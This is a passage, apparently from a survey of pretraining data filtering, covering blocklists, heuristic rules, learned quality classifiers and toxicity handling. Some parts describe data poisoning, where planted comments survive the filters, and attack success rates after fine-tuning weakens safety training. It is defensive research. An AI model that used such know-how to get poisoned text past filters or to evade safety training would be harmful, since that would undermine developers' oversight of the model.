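Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the others contained hate speech, which the rule was also meant to remove, but others covered medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care.

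They then looked at mentions of 22 identity terms, using a measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [ P(mentioned and removed) / (P(mentioned) × P(removed)) ]

A term's score is zero if the list removes pages containing it at the same rate as other pages, and positive if it removes them more often. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian" and "gay", scored highest, partly because of pornography. In a sample of 50 documents, the researchers judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several were about subjects such as same-sex marriage. This small sample suggests that the list was often right to remove these pages but also removed many that it should have kept.

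The last test used a model developed from 60 million tweets and US census data to estimate each document's dialect. The word list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. One cause may be that the list includes some slurs that members of the group use among themselves without offence, and matching words against a list cannot distinguish that use from an insult.

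The dialect model classifies the text rather than the author, and it may be less accurate on web pages than on tweets. It labeled 0.07% of the finished corpus as African American English. If the list removed 42% of such text, the share before filtering was about 0.11%, so the list cannot explain most of the scarcity. Other possible causes are the makeup of the crawl, the language detector and errors by the dialect model itself.

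Dodge and colleagues advised against using word blocklists to filter web corpora. They also pointed out that hateful or lewd text can contain none of the listed words, for instance when it relies on innuendo. They did not measure the recall of C4's blocklist, which would have required looking for offensive pages among those that C4 kept.

### Cheap, open to inspection and blind to meaning

Rules remained popular because they are fast and need little computing power. A program can count words and symbols without running a neural network, and it can check each page separately, so the work divides easily among many machines. Rules are also easier to inspect than learned scores. Anyone can find out why the hen page disappeared from C4, and Dodge and colleagues could measure the effect of one rule by leaving it out.

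But a rule that counts words doesn't check what they mean. If line 5 of the hen page said that a young cockerel has a "smaller and paler" comb, the page would be false, and every rule above would still treat it the same way. Google's patent archive contributed more text to C4 than any other website. Many of its documents are machine translations and some started as imperfect scans, but they passed because they are long and consist of complete sentences. Planted text can pass for the same reason. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, 28.8% of pages with comments passed the heuristic rules used for Dolma 3, the training corpus for Olmo 3.

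Some website owners run "tarpits", programs that feed endless generated nonsense to AI crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports what happens to such text in the DataComp-LM pipeline, which applies heuristic rules before a learned quality classifier. Pages from tarpits that use Markov chains, which choose each word according to the words before it, survived more often than ordinary crawled pages because nearly all of them pass as English, compared with 24.3% of the raw crawl. Language identification removed 93.9% of the text from another tarpit, Iocaine, and the Gopher rules removed the rest. When applied directly to the Iocaine text, the classifier rated 89.7% of it worth keeping. The rules can therefore catch nonsense that a classifier would accept, although some kinds pass both.

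### The rules in current pipelines

FineWeb uses the Gopher rules with their original thresholds, but only some of C4's rules. Its developers chose among the C4 rules by training models with 1.71 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of the same crawl. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that the punctuation rule produced the largest gain of any single C4 rule on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible ending for a passage, but also deleted about 30% of the tokens. The other C4 rules in the test together removed only about 7% and did better than the punctuation rule alone. The developers kept those rules and dropped the punctuation rule because it removed too much text. They also did not adopt C4's list of bad words.

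They then looked for cheaper replacements. Earlier developers had mostly set thresholds by reading samples of data. FineWeb's compared more than 50 statistics on two versions of a 2013 snapshot, one of which was known to train better models, and picked cut-offs where the worse version had more pages. This gave 16 candidate rules, and three did best in training runs:

- Drop a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation (this removed 10% of tokens).
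- Drop it if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines (12% of tokens). Gopher's limit is 20%.
- Drop it if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters (4% of tokens).

Together they removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. The hen page would pass all three, since five of its eight lines end in punctuation and none is a duplicate.

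*Dolma* (2024), which describes a forerunner of the Olmo 3 corpus, reports similar evidence but the opposite decision. The punctuation rule was again the best of C4's rules. Used alone, it worked better than all of C4's rules together and better than all of Gopher's, and combining it with Gopher's rules worked best. Dolma's developers therefore kept the punctuation rule and dropped the rest of C4's. Both teams agreed that the rule improves the text, but they disagreed on whether the improvement was worth the tokens it removed.

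Dolma 3 still relies heavily on Gopher-style rules, and Graf and colleagues report that these include the requirement of two stop words. Its English threshold is 0.65, compared with 0.99 for C4, though the two pipelines use different language detectors. A pipeline with looser individual rules can still remove more pages overall. In a sample of English pages from Common Crawl, *Anti-AI in the Wild* found that 46.8% survived C4's process and only 33.2% survived FineWeb's, which also removes near-copies. These figures don't account for the lines that C4 deletes from the pages it keeps.

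URL blocklists do some of the filtering that the word list once did. FineWeb uses one to exclude adult sites, and Dolma 3 also filters by address. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a small German-first model, describes UT1, a blocklist whose categories include adult sites, advertising, malware, phishing and fake news. Checking an address takes little compute because it can happen before text extraction. The check also depends on the site rather than the vocabulary, so a medical page can use the same words as a pornographic one and still get in. However, a blocklist only covers sites that somebody has already reported, and it can't remove one bad comment from a respectable site.

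Developers have also had to adapt the rules to different kinds of text. The punctuation rule did not suit mC4, a multilingual version of C4, because many languages do not use English end marks. According to Albalak and colleagues, mC4 instead requires at least three lines of 200 characters or more. The rules also suit program code poorly, because it is full of symbols and short lines. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that first separates web pages by subject. For code, the pipeline removes a page that fails the rules only if its learned quality score is also low. *CuraWeb* likewise varies its heuristic thresholds by subject.

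These choices rest mostly on training runs with small models and limited computing power, and the results may not carry over to larger models. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much of a Common Crawl sample remained after each of several filters. Gopher's repetition rules alone left 45.3% of the tokens, the stop-word rule 50.4% and an English filter 28.2%. A larger set that includes all three left 13%, compared with the about 6% that the three would leave if they were independent, so many pages must fail several rules.

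Mohri and colleagues then trained models of different sizes on the filtered and unfiltered text. The smallest models did better with filtering, as earlier developers had found. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained on it for long enough.

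## Learned quality scores, ranking and thresholds, 2019 to 2026

Filters that count words and symbols remove a lot of junk but can't distinguish a clear explanation from a dull one. Model-based filters try to do this by learning from examples. A developer picks text that a good training set should contain, and a model scores each web page by how closely it resembles that text. Four designs published between 2019 and 2024 account for much of current practice. They differ in the scoring model, and even more in the text the developers chose as good.

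### Perplexity under a model of Wikipedia

*CCNet* scores text by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Its developers trained a small model on Wikipedia in each of 48 languages. These are 5-gram models, which estimate the probability of a token from the four tokens before it, using counts from the training text. For a paragraph of N tokens to which the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N,

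perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If each of four tokens has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. If one of the four is a technical term with a probability of 1/1,000, the perplexity rises to about 32. A low perplexity means the text's word sequences are common in Wikipedia.

The pipeline removes repeated paragraphs, identifies each page's language, computes the page's perplexity with the model for that language, and divides the pages into three equal groups called head, middle and tail. Each language has its own cut-offs. The developers had about 45 times as much Wikipedia text for English as for Gujarati, and they suspected that such differences in the amount of text affected the scores more than page quality did.

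To check the ranking, the developers trained word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) on each third and tested them on analogies. The English vectors scored 77.9% when trained on the head, 74.2% on the middle and 62.0% on the tail. The Polish scores fell in the same order, but only from 65.3% to 59.9%. The tail contained keyword lists, but also conversational blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon. The developers decided not to delete anything based on the quality score, because some of that text could be useful.

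### Reference text against raw crawl

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes the classifier OpenAI used to filter GPT-3's training data. Unlike a model trained only on Wikipedia, it was trained on examples of what to reject as well as what to keep. The positive examples came from Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The negative examples were unfiltered Common Crawl. The classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up a learned weight for each feature of the text and converts the total to a score s between 0 and 1.

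The negative examples came from a raw crawl, which also contains good pages, so the classifier learned to tell pages in the reference collections from pages in the crawl.

OpenAI used a random threshold instead of a fixed one. For each page, it drew a number τ from a Pareto distribution, which mostly produces small numbers and occasionally large ones, and kept the page if τ > 1 − s, where s is the page's quality score. The parameter α controls how strict the filter is. With the NumPy function that OpenAI used, the chance of keeping a page is (2 − s)^(−α).

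| Classifier score | Chance of keeping, α = 3 | Chance of keeping, α = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 29.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 75.1% | 42.4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

OpenAI used α = 9. Filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, about 1.3% of the original size. The random draw keeps some pages unlike the reference text, which a fixed threshold would exclude. However, even a score of 0 doesn't guarantee removal. Of 100,000 pages with that score, about 195 would get through.

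*The Pile* (2021), which describes an open training corpus, reports using the same rule with a different classifier. The rule kept 58.9% of pages at α = 1, 23.9% at α = 3 and 6.0% at α = 9, and the developers chose α = 3 because it gave them the amount of text they needed. It is hard to judge how strict a filter is from α alone, because strictness also depends on how the classifier's scores are distributed.

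### A fastText score, worked by hand

*DataComp-LM* uses fastText, a program that classifies text quickly without a large neural network. FastText stores a vector for each word, averages the vectors of a document's words, and passes the average through one linear layer. Training adjusts the vectors and the layer's weights together until positive examples score high and negative ones score low.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, the layer's weights are 1.5 and −1.0, and its constant is −0.6. Scoring the text "why iron rusts" then takes four steps.

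1. Look up the vectors: *why* (2.0, 0.4), *iron* (0.6, 0.2), *rusts* (1.0, 0.0).
2. Average them: (1.2, 0.2).
3. Apply the linear layer: 1.5 × 1.2 − 1.0 × 0.2 − 0.6 = 1.0.
4. Convert the result to a probability: 1 / (1 + e^(−1.0)) ≈ 0.73.

For "buy iron cheap", suppose *buy* has the vector (−0.9, 1.1) and *cheap* has (−0.6, 1.1). The average of the three word vectors is (−0.3, 0.8), the linear layer gives −1.85, and the probability is about 0.14. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the text about rust and drops the advertisement.

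An average of single words ignores their order, so "rusts iron why" would also score 0.73. The DataComp-LM classifier also uses pairs of neighbouring words, which captures a little of the order, but no step in the calculation identifies the claim in a sentence.

### The DataComp-LM trials

The project's developers compared seven ways of scoring pages that had already passed heuristic filters. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 28.8 billion tokens for each method, then scored each model with CORE, an average over 22 tasks on which random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

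| How the filter chooses pages | CORE |
|---|---|
| Heuristic rules only, no learned score | 27.5 |
| How likely other pages are to link to it (top 20%) | 26.1 |
| Removal of pages with similar meaning | 27.1 |
| Linear classifier on a neural network's representation of the text | 27.2 |
| A language model's answer on whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Perplexity | 29.0 |
| How often the right word is among a model's top guesses | 29.2 |
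| fastText | 30.2 |

FastText, the classifier that needed the least compute, did best in the comparison, and three of the seven methods did worse than heuristic rules alone. The developers could not fully measure how much scores vary between repeated runs, so the 0.2-point gap between the second- and third-ranked methods may be noise.

The choice of positive examples mattered more. In a larger trial, the developers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens, and filtered the training data using fastText classifiers with different sets of positive examples. One set combined OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, with popular posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people give simple explanations. The other sets were closer to those used for GPT-3.

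| Positive examples | Share kept | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and simple explanations | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| Instructions and simple explanations | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2% |
| Instructions and simple explanations | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2% |
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Reddit-linked pages | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0% |

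The MMLU scores are too close to chance to be very informative, but the CORE gap of 3.5 points between the new positive examples and the GPT-3 mixture is large. A model of the same size trained on RefinedWeb, a corpus cleaned with only rules and deduplication, scored 36.9 on CORE. Filtering by resemblance to Wikipedia, or to pages linked from Reddit, therefore seems to have been worse than using no classifier, although the starting data was not identical.

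The developers found that human judgments of quality had only limited value for identifying text that trains good models.

### A large model's ratings

According to *The FineWeb Datasets*, the developers used labels from a language model to build the filter for FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb.

1. Llama 3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, rated 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5, adding points as a page met successive criteria. The prompt asked it to focus on primary and middle-school knowledge, so that it would not favour highly technical pages.
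2. A small pretrained model converted each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content.
3. The developers fitted a linear regression that predicts Llama's rating from the embedding, using 410,000 of the pages.
4. They ran this small filter over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, rounded each prediction to a whole number, and kept pages with a 3 or higher.

Running the small filter took 6,000 hours on NVIDIA H100 processors. Rating every page with Llama itself would have cost far more.

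On the remaining 50,000 rated pages, the filter reached an F1 score of 82% with a cutoff of 3. F1 combines the share of kept pages that Llama rated 3 or higher with the share of pages rated 3 or higher that the filter kept. F1 is calculated here as if Llama's ratings were correct, so it rises when the small filter copies Llama's errors.

The developers then trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. Educational filtering raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. The model trained on the filtered corpus reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens. The model trained on Matrix, the next-best open corpus on that test, needed about 300 billion tokens to reach the same score.

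*DataComp-LM* compares the two filtered corpora using 7-billion-parameter models trained on 280 billion tokens. Training on its own corpus gave scores of 48.9 on CORE and 50.8% on MMLU, compared with 41.9 and 37.3% for FineWeb-Edu. The DataComp-LM developers had used these measures to choose their filter, so some advantage was to be expected.

### Moving the threshold

A stricter threshold changes what kind of text remains as well as how much. In an invented example, a classifier trained on encyclopedias and simple explanations scores eight pages about metal.

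| Page | Score | Cut at 0.2 | Cut at 0.5 | Cut at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum answer on why iron rusts | 0.94 | keep | keep | keep |
| Encyclopedia entry on iron | 0.83 | keep | keep | keep |
| School worksheet | 0.71 | keep | keep | drop |
| News report on a steelworks | 0.58 | keep | keep | drop |
| Welder's blog | 0.39 | keep | drop | drop |
| Poem about a rusty gate | 0.26 | keep | drop | drop |
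| Scrap-metal price list | 0.15 | drop | drop | drop |
| Keyword spam | 0.04 | drop | drop | drop |

A threshold of 0.2 already removes all the junk, which is the price list and the spam. Raising it to 0.8 only deletes four pages that people wrote for readers. The two remaining pages are most like the classifier's positive examples.

Even so, stricter filtering gave better results over the range that *DataComp-LM* tested, as the rows for 10%, 15% and 20% show. This is probably partly because its trials had more text than they needed. The models trained on 138 billion tokens started from a pool of 7.85 trillion, so they needed less than 2% of it. A developer who needs most of the pool can't be so selective. FineWeb-Edu's developers chose a threshold of 3 as the best compromise between knowledge tests and other tests, such as HellaSwag. A threshold of 2 would have kept about four times as many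 tokens.

Developers usually choose thresholds with small models, which worked well in the DataComp-LM trials. Ten datasets' scores on 400-million-parameter models had a correlation of 0.84 with their scores on 7-billion-parameter models, and the correlation was 0.98 when the smaller models had 3 billion parameters. The trials kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed, so they don't show what happens when a developer trains for much longer on the same text.

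A percentile cut also depends on how a classifier spreads its scores. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of how filters affect different websites, compared several filters by removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages under each. Two language-identification programs gave so many pages identical scores that the researchers had to remove the bottom 5.2% and 8.7% instead. They also found that quality classifiers based on regression gave low scores to most Common Crawl pages. When scores cluster like this, a small change in a fixed threshold can add or remove many pages.

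### Thresholds by topic and combined scores

A single threshold also changes the mix of subjects. FineWeb-Edu has a much larger share of pages on education, history and politics than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, law, entertainment and travel.

Graf and colleagues describe how the Dolma 3 pipeline limits this effect by setting a separate threshold for fastText quality scores in each topic. Suppose most science pages score between 0.3 and 0.9 and most fashion pages between 0.05 and 0.4. A single cut at 0.5 would remove nearly all the fashion pages, while cutting the bottom 40% of each topic would keep the better pages in both.

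A page with a planted comment that praises one car maker therefore only has to score well compared with other pages about cars. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, the quality filter kept 47.1% of the pages with planted comments that reached it.

Other developers combine several scores. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC corpus uses an ensemble of classifiers because any one of them misses pages that another would rate highly. If two classifiers each select 10% of the pages and half of each selection overlaps with the other, keeping pages selected by either one gives 15% of the pool, while requiring both gives 5%. The first rule preserves more variety but gives a poisoned page two chances to pass.

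A corpus can also be built from one that was already filtered. *GneissWeb* describes a 2025 corpus built from FineWeb, so its developers could not recover pages that FineWeb's filters had removed. Scores can determine how often a page is repeated, as in Olmo 3. Mohri and colleagues cite Fang and colleagues (2025), who found that repeating high-scoring text can work better than using a larger, loosely filtered set when computing power is limited.

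### Whose writing scores well

Critics of these filters object that the reference texts come from a narrow group of writers. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from its published description and applied it to 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 US high schools. They could match each school to public data on local wealth, education and population.

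They then estimated how each factor related to a school's average score while holding the others constant, using 968 of the schools. The average rose by about one percentage point with each of these differences:

- 14 points more of the county's population living in urban areas,
- 17 points more of local adults with a college degree,
- house prices twice as high, or
- four times as many students.

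Each effect is small, but they add up. By the published estimates, one school's average score would be about 0.11 higher than another's if its county were 80 percentage points more urban, the share of graduates among local adults were 40 points higher, and house prices and enrollment were both four times as high. Under GPT-3's keeping rule, that difference could nearly double an article's chance of inclusion, from 0.8% at a score of 0.30 to 1.5% at 0.41.

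The comparison of schools has limitations. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and the sample was not random because it covered only schools that used a particular website template. The comparison also did not adjust for topic, so students at wealthier schools may have scored higher partly because they wrote more about national politics. In a separate analysis of opinion pieces, articles entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. Topic-specific thresholds should reduce the part of the gap that comes from subject matter, but they would do less about differences in style. Pieces that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower even after adjustment for topic and length.

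Gururangan and colleagues accept that every filter has to favor some kinds of text, and they ask developers to document those preferences and check whom they exclude. Better benchmark results justify a filter only for the skills that the benchmarks test. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that the model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and program code, while the model trained on ordinary FineWeb was better on Reddit posts and tweets in African American English. FineWeb-Edu's filter has a different design from GPT-3's, but it also seems to make models better at predicting formal writing and worse at predicting everyday writing.

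### When stricter filtering hurts

The other objection is that a quality score is only a proxy for what a developer wants, and selecting too hard on it can backfire. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested this with GPT-3's rule for keeping pages and a fastText classifier that compared Reddit-linked pages with raw crawl. He made six training sets, discarding from 41% to 93% of pages, and used more raw text for the stricter settings to keep every set at 40 gigabytes. He trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set.

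As filtering became stricter, average accuracy over 13 tasks first rose and then fell. The strictest setting was best for almost none of the tasks. Every dataset was the same size, so a shortage of text can't explain the decline.

Gao's explanation was Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people select on it. Suppose a page's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Pages that score 4 points above average then have an expected quality only 2 points above average, and error accounts for the other 2. But expected quality still rises by half a point for every point of score, so this simple model predicts no decline. Something else has to make the language models worse, such as a loss of variety or errors that are much larger at the extremes.

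Gao also found evidence for a loss of variety. He used another classifier to estimate how much of each filtered set resembled books. The share stayed roughly constant until the filter was discarding about 60% of pages, then dropped sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts declined even earlier. Both kinds of text are worth keeping, though they don't look much like a typical page linked from Reddit.

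In *DataComp-LM*, the strictest cut did best when the positive examples were better, so strict filtering is not harmful in itself. The paper's poor results with Reddit-linked pages as positive examples agree with Gao's, which suggests that the choice of proxy was a large part of the problem. Gao did not expect his thresholds to carry over to other classifiers or datasets.

How strict a filter should be also depends on the developer's computing power. Mohri and colleagues cite Goyal and colleagues (2024), who found that thresholds for image-and-text models should loosen as computing power grows. Mohri and colleagues argue that with enough computing power, it is best not to filter at all. They also cite Saada and colleagues (2025), who found that a quality classifier can improve benchmark results without making a model better at predicting high-quality text. If so, "quality" is a misleading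 name for what such a classifier selects.

### Resemblance, truth and intent

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether their copy of the GPT-3 filter separated reliable news from unreliable news. They scored 9,900 articles from outlets that fact-checkers rated highly and 7,700 from outlets with poor ratings, and found no significant difference. With that many articles, a large difference would probably have shown up. The filter also scored Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays lower than non-fiction. For essays from an English-language exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did.

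The fastText example shows how a false text can score almost as well as a true one. Changing *iron* to *gold* makes the text "why gold rusts", which is false because gold doesn't rust. But *gold* and *iron* appear in similar documents and would probably have similar vectors. If *gold* is (0.6, 0.5), the score falls only from 0.73 to 0.71, and the text still passes the 0.5 threshold. FineWeb-Edu's filter starts from a much more capable rater, Llama, which may well have marked down some pages with obvious errors. But Llama was rating educational value, and a well-written lesson with one wrong fact can still look educational.

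These filters can't judge intent either, because they compute a score from the text alone. The same kind of classifier can be trained on different labels to detect other things, such as dangerous knowledge, because a text that teaches a dangerous subject has to discuss it. Poisoned text may contain no such sign for a classifier to learn from.

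## Toxic text: delete it, label it or keep it, 2021 to 2026

Quality filters leave a good deal of offensive text in a corpus. Developers who want to remove it use a toxicity classifier, a model trained to recognise abusive language. Researchers first studied how strict such a filter should be. More recently, they have asked whether developers should delete toxic text at all, since a model might learn to avoid toxic language better if the text is labelled, rewritten or even left unchanged.

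### From a passage to a training filter

Much of this research relies on Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. Its developers had people rate online comments, then trained a model to predict the ratings. The model gives a passage a score from 0 to 1, which estimates the chance that a reader would find it toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. A score of 0.2 means that about one reader in five would call the passage toxic. The score doesn't measure danger, so polite instructions for building a weapon could score close to 0.

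A threshold turns this score into a training filter. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) compares thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Suppose a cookery page scores 0.02, a news report of an assault 0.08, a memoir about racism 0.15 and a string of slurs 0.90. A threshold of 0.2 removes only the slurs. Lowering it to 0.1 also removes the memoir, and lowering it to 0.05 also removes the news report, even though fewer than one reader in ten would call the report toxic.

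Long pages need an extra rule because a classifier can process only a limited amount of text at once. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, split each page into chunks and used the highest chunk score as the page's score. This catches a single abusive passage, but it makes longer harmless pages more likely to be removed by mistake. If each harmless chunk had a 1% chance of scoring too high, and the errors were independent, a harmless page of 50 chunks would have a 39% chance of removal.

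### What strict filters cost

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* gives the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on data filtered at each threshold. Lower loss means better prediction.

| Training data | Loss on high-toxicity web text | Loss on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| Cut at 0.2 | 3.16 | 2.93 |
| Cut at 0.1 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| Cut at 0.05 | 3.52 | 3.14 |

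If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the strictest filter lowered the typical probability of each correct token by about 59% on the toxic text and 24% on Wikipedia. A developer may not mind a model that predicts insults badly, but the worse predictions on Wikipedia are clearly a side effect.

Classifiers score some harmless text as toxic. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* notes that they tend to be less accurate on writing by or about marginalised groups, and reports that detoxified models covered both kinds of writing less well. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports a similar effect from methods that detoxify a model after pretraining. The models became worse at continuing text in African American English, because the methods often treated the dialect, and mentions of minority identities, as signs of toxicity. C4's word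 list had removed the same kinds of text, so replacing a list with a trained classifier did not solve the problem.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that toxicity filters made models generate less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it. Later fine-tuning reduced both effects but did not eliminate them. A company building a comment moderator may therefore prefer a different corpus from a company building a polite chatbot.

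### The case for deletion

Deleting toxic text changes the base model (the model as it stands after pretraining), so it works even without further safety measures. Some of the clearest evidence comes from researchers who argue for keeping toxic text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one model on C4 alone and another on a mixture with 10% of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with much abuse. They used Perspective API to score the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100. On prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about 13 demographic groups, the model trained without 4chan scored 41.4 and the one trained with it scored 49.5. On Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw out toxic endings, the scores were 31.2 without 4chan and 46.1 with it.

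A cleaner base model matters most to developers who release their models' weights, since anyone who downloads them can leave out the safeguards added later. Post-training may also be less thorough than it looks, since Lee and colleagues (2024), cited by Li and colleagues, found that alignment training bypasses the mechanism behind toxic output without removing it.

Deleting toxic text need not reduce a model's general ability much. Maini and colleagues trained one model only on pages that their classifier rated completely safe. It averaged 42.7% over nine benchmarks, compared with 42.8% for a model trained on unfiltered data.

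Removing a subject from training data can make it easier to teach a model to refuse questions about it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports this for medical and biological knowledge when single tokens were filtered, though filtering whole documents worked less well. A model that has never read about a subject may only have to refuse what looks unfamiliar. This probably doesn't work for toxicity, because insults mostly consist of words that also appear in clean text.

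### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

Maini and colleagues instead tried to keep the information in harmful pages while changing what a model learns from it. Their definition of harm went beyond rudeness to include fraud, malware and violence.

1. *Score.* GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5. Two cheaper classifiers then scored the corpus, and each page received the higher of their two scores. This raises recall but also produces more false positives.
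2. *Rewrite.* For pages scored 1 to 3, a small Llama model wrote new versions that kept the facts and explained the harm. A page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.
3. *Refuse.* The most harmful pages, scored 4 or 5, became dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines and explains why.
4. *Teach.* The same model turned those dialogues into articles about why the behaviour is wrong.
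5. *Label.* A special marker went into unsafe passages at random, at 5% of the token positions. It never appeared in safe text.
6. *Steer.* When the finished model generates text, a procedure called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations. It discards the half after which the marker is most likely to come next, then keeps the most probable of the rest.

Scoring the text was difficult. When the researchers tried Llama 3.1 as a rater, it gave a score of 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation. Older tools, including the profanity checker used for The Pile, agreed very poorly with GPT-4o-mini's ratings, although those ratings come from a single model and may also be wrong.

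The team pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters and gave them all ordinary instruction training, including examples of refusals. At that point every model had an attack success rate near zero, meaning it complied with almost no harmful requests. The team then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Even harmless fine-tuning like this can weaken safety training. The next table gives attack success rates after this fine-tuning. From the third row down, each row adds to the one above.

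| Pretraining data or method | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| With moral education articles | 20.0% |
| With labels and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Labels worked much better when they were included in pretraining. A model trained on them only during later instruction training had an attack success rate of about 30%. Even before any post-training, the safety-pretrained base model complied with 11% of harmful requests, compared with 44% for the standard one.

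The second row is the main evidence against deletion, but it shows a difference of only five points and comes from an extreme filter that dropped even pages with a score of 1. The table has no row for a filter that deletes only the worst pages. It also has no row for safe pages plus refusal dialogues, so it can't show whether the model would have done as well without the rewritten pages.

Other methods use either labels or rewriting. Li and colleagues tested MEDA, a 2023 method that adds each text's Perspective score during pretraining. A user then starts the prompt with "toxicity: 0" to ask for clean text. MEDA lowered toxicity from 41.4 to 22.0 on ToxiGen, but only from 31.2 to 28.3 on Real Toxicity Prompts. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a method that rewrites only the toxic spans in a document. On GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, the method cut the probability of toxic output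 from 0.42 to 0.18.

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends labelling from one warning to 844 features of the upcoming text. A separate part of the model processes these labels, and ordinary text can't alter them, which is meant to stop a hostile prompt from overriding the controls. The resulting models resisted such prompts better than comparable models with ordinary controls, but the test measured steering in general rather than toxicity filtering.

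### Keeping toxic text

The argument for keeping toxic text starts from how a neural network stores concepts. A common theory holds that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activations. A network has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap of concept i with

entanglement of i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

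where each v is a direction of length 1. If the directions for "toxic" and "medical" had a product of 0.8, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity would also push them 0.8 units away from medicine. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve features, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. They reasoned that a model which had seen more toxic text might likewise have a cleaner direction for toxicity, and so be easier to correct.

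To test this, they trained Olmo-1B, a language model with one billion parameters, on six mixtures of C4 and 4chan text. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice.

They then looked for toxicity inside the models with probes, simple linear classifiers that read a network's activations. Each probe used one attention head (a small unit of the network) to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the 25% model than in the C4 model. But the 25% model had more heads whose probes were unusually accurate, and the next step uses those heads.

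That step, inference-time intervention, shifts the activations of the 30 best attention heads away from toxicity while the model generates text. The researchers compared it with a prompt that asks for respectful language and with two post-training methods, supervised fine-tuning on example answers and DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity on ToxiGen, with the loss on ordinary web text in brackets.

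| Treatment | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Prompt | 32.1 (2.62) | 29.1 (2.62) |
| Weak intervention | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Medium intervention | 28.3 (2.72) | 8.2 (2.85) |
| Strong intervention | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 (2.68) | 37.6 (2.71) |
| DPO | 38.9 (2.71) | 27.5 (2.73) |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the C4 model before treatment but less toxic after every treatment. Even with weak intervention, it was less toxic than the C4 model with strong intervention, and it lost far less of its ability to predict ordinary text. Once the share of 4chan text passed 10%, adding more made the results after intervention worse again.

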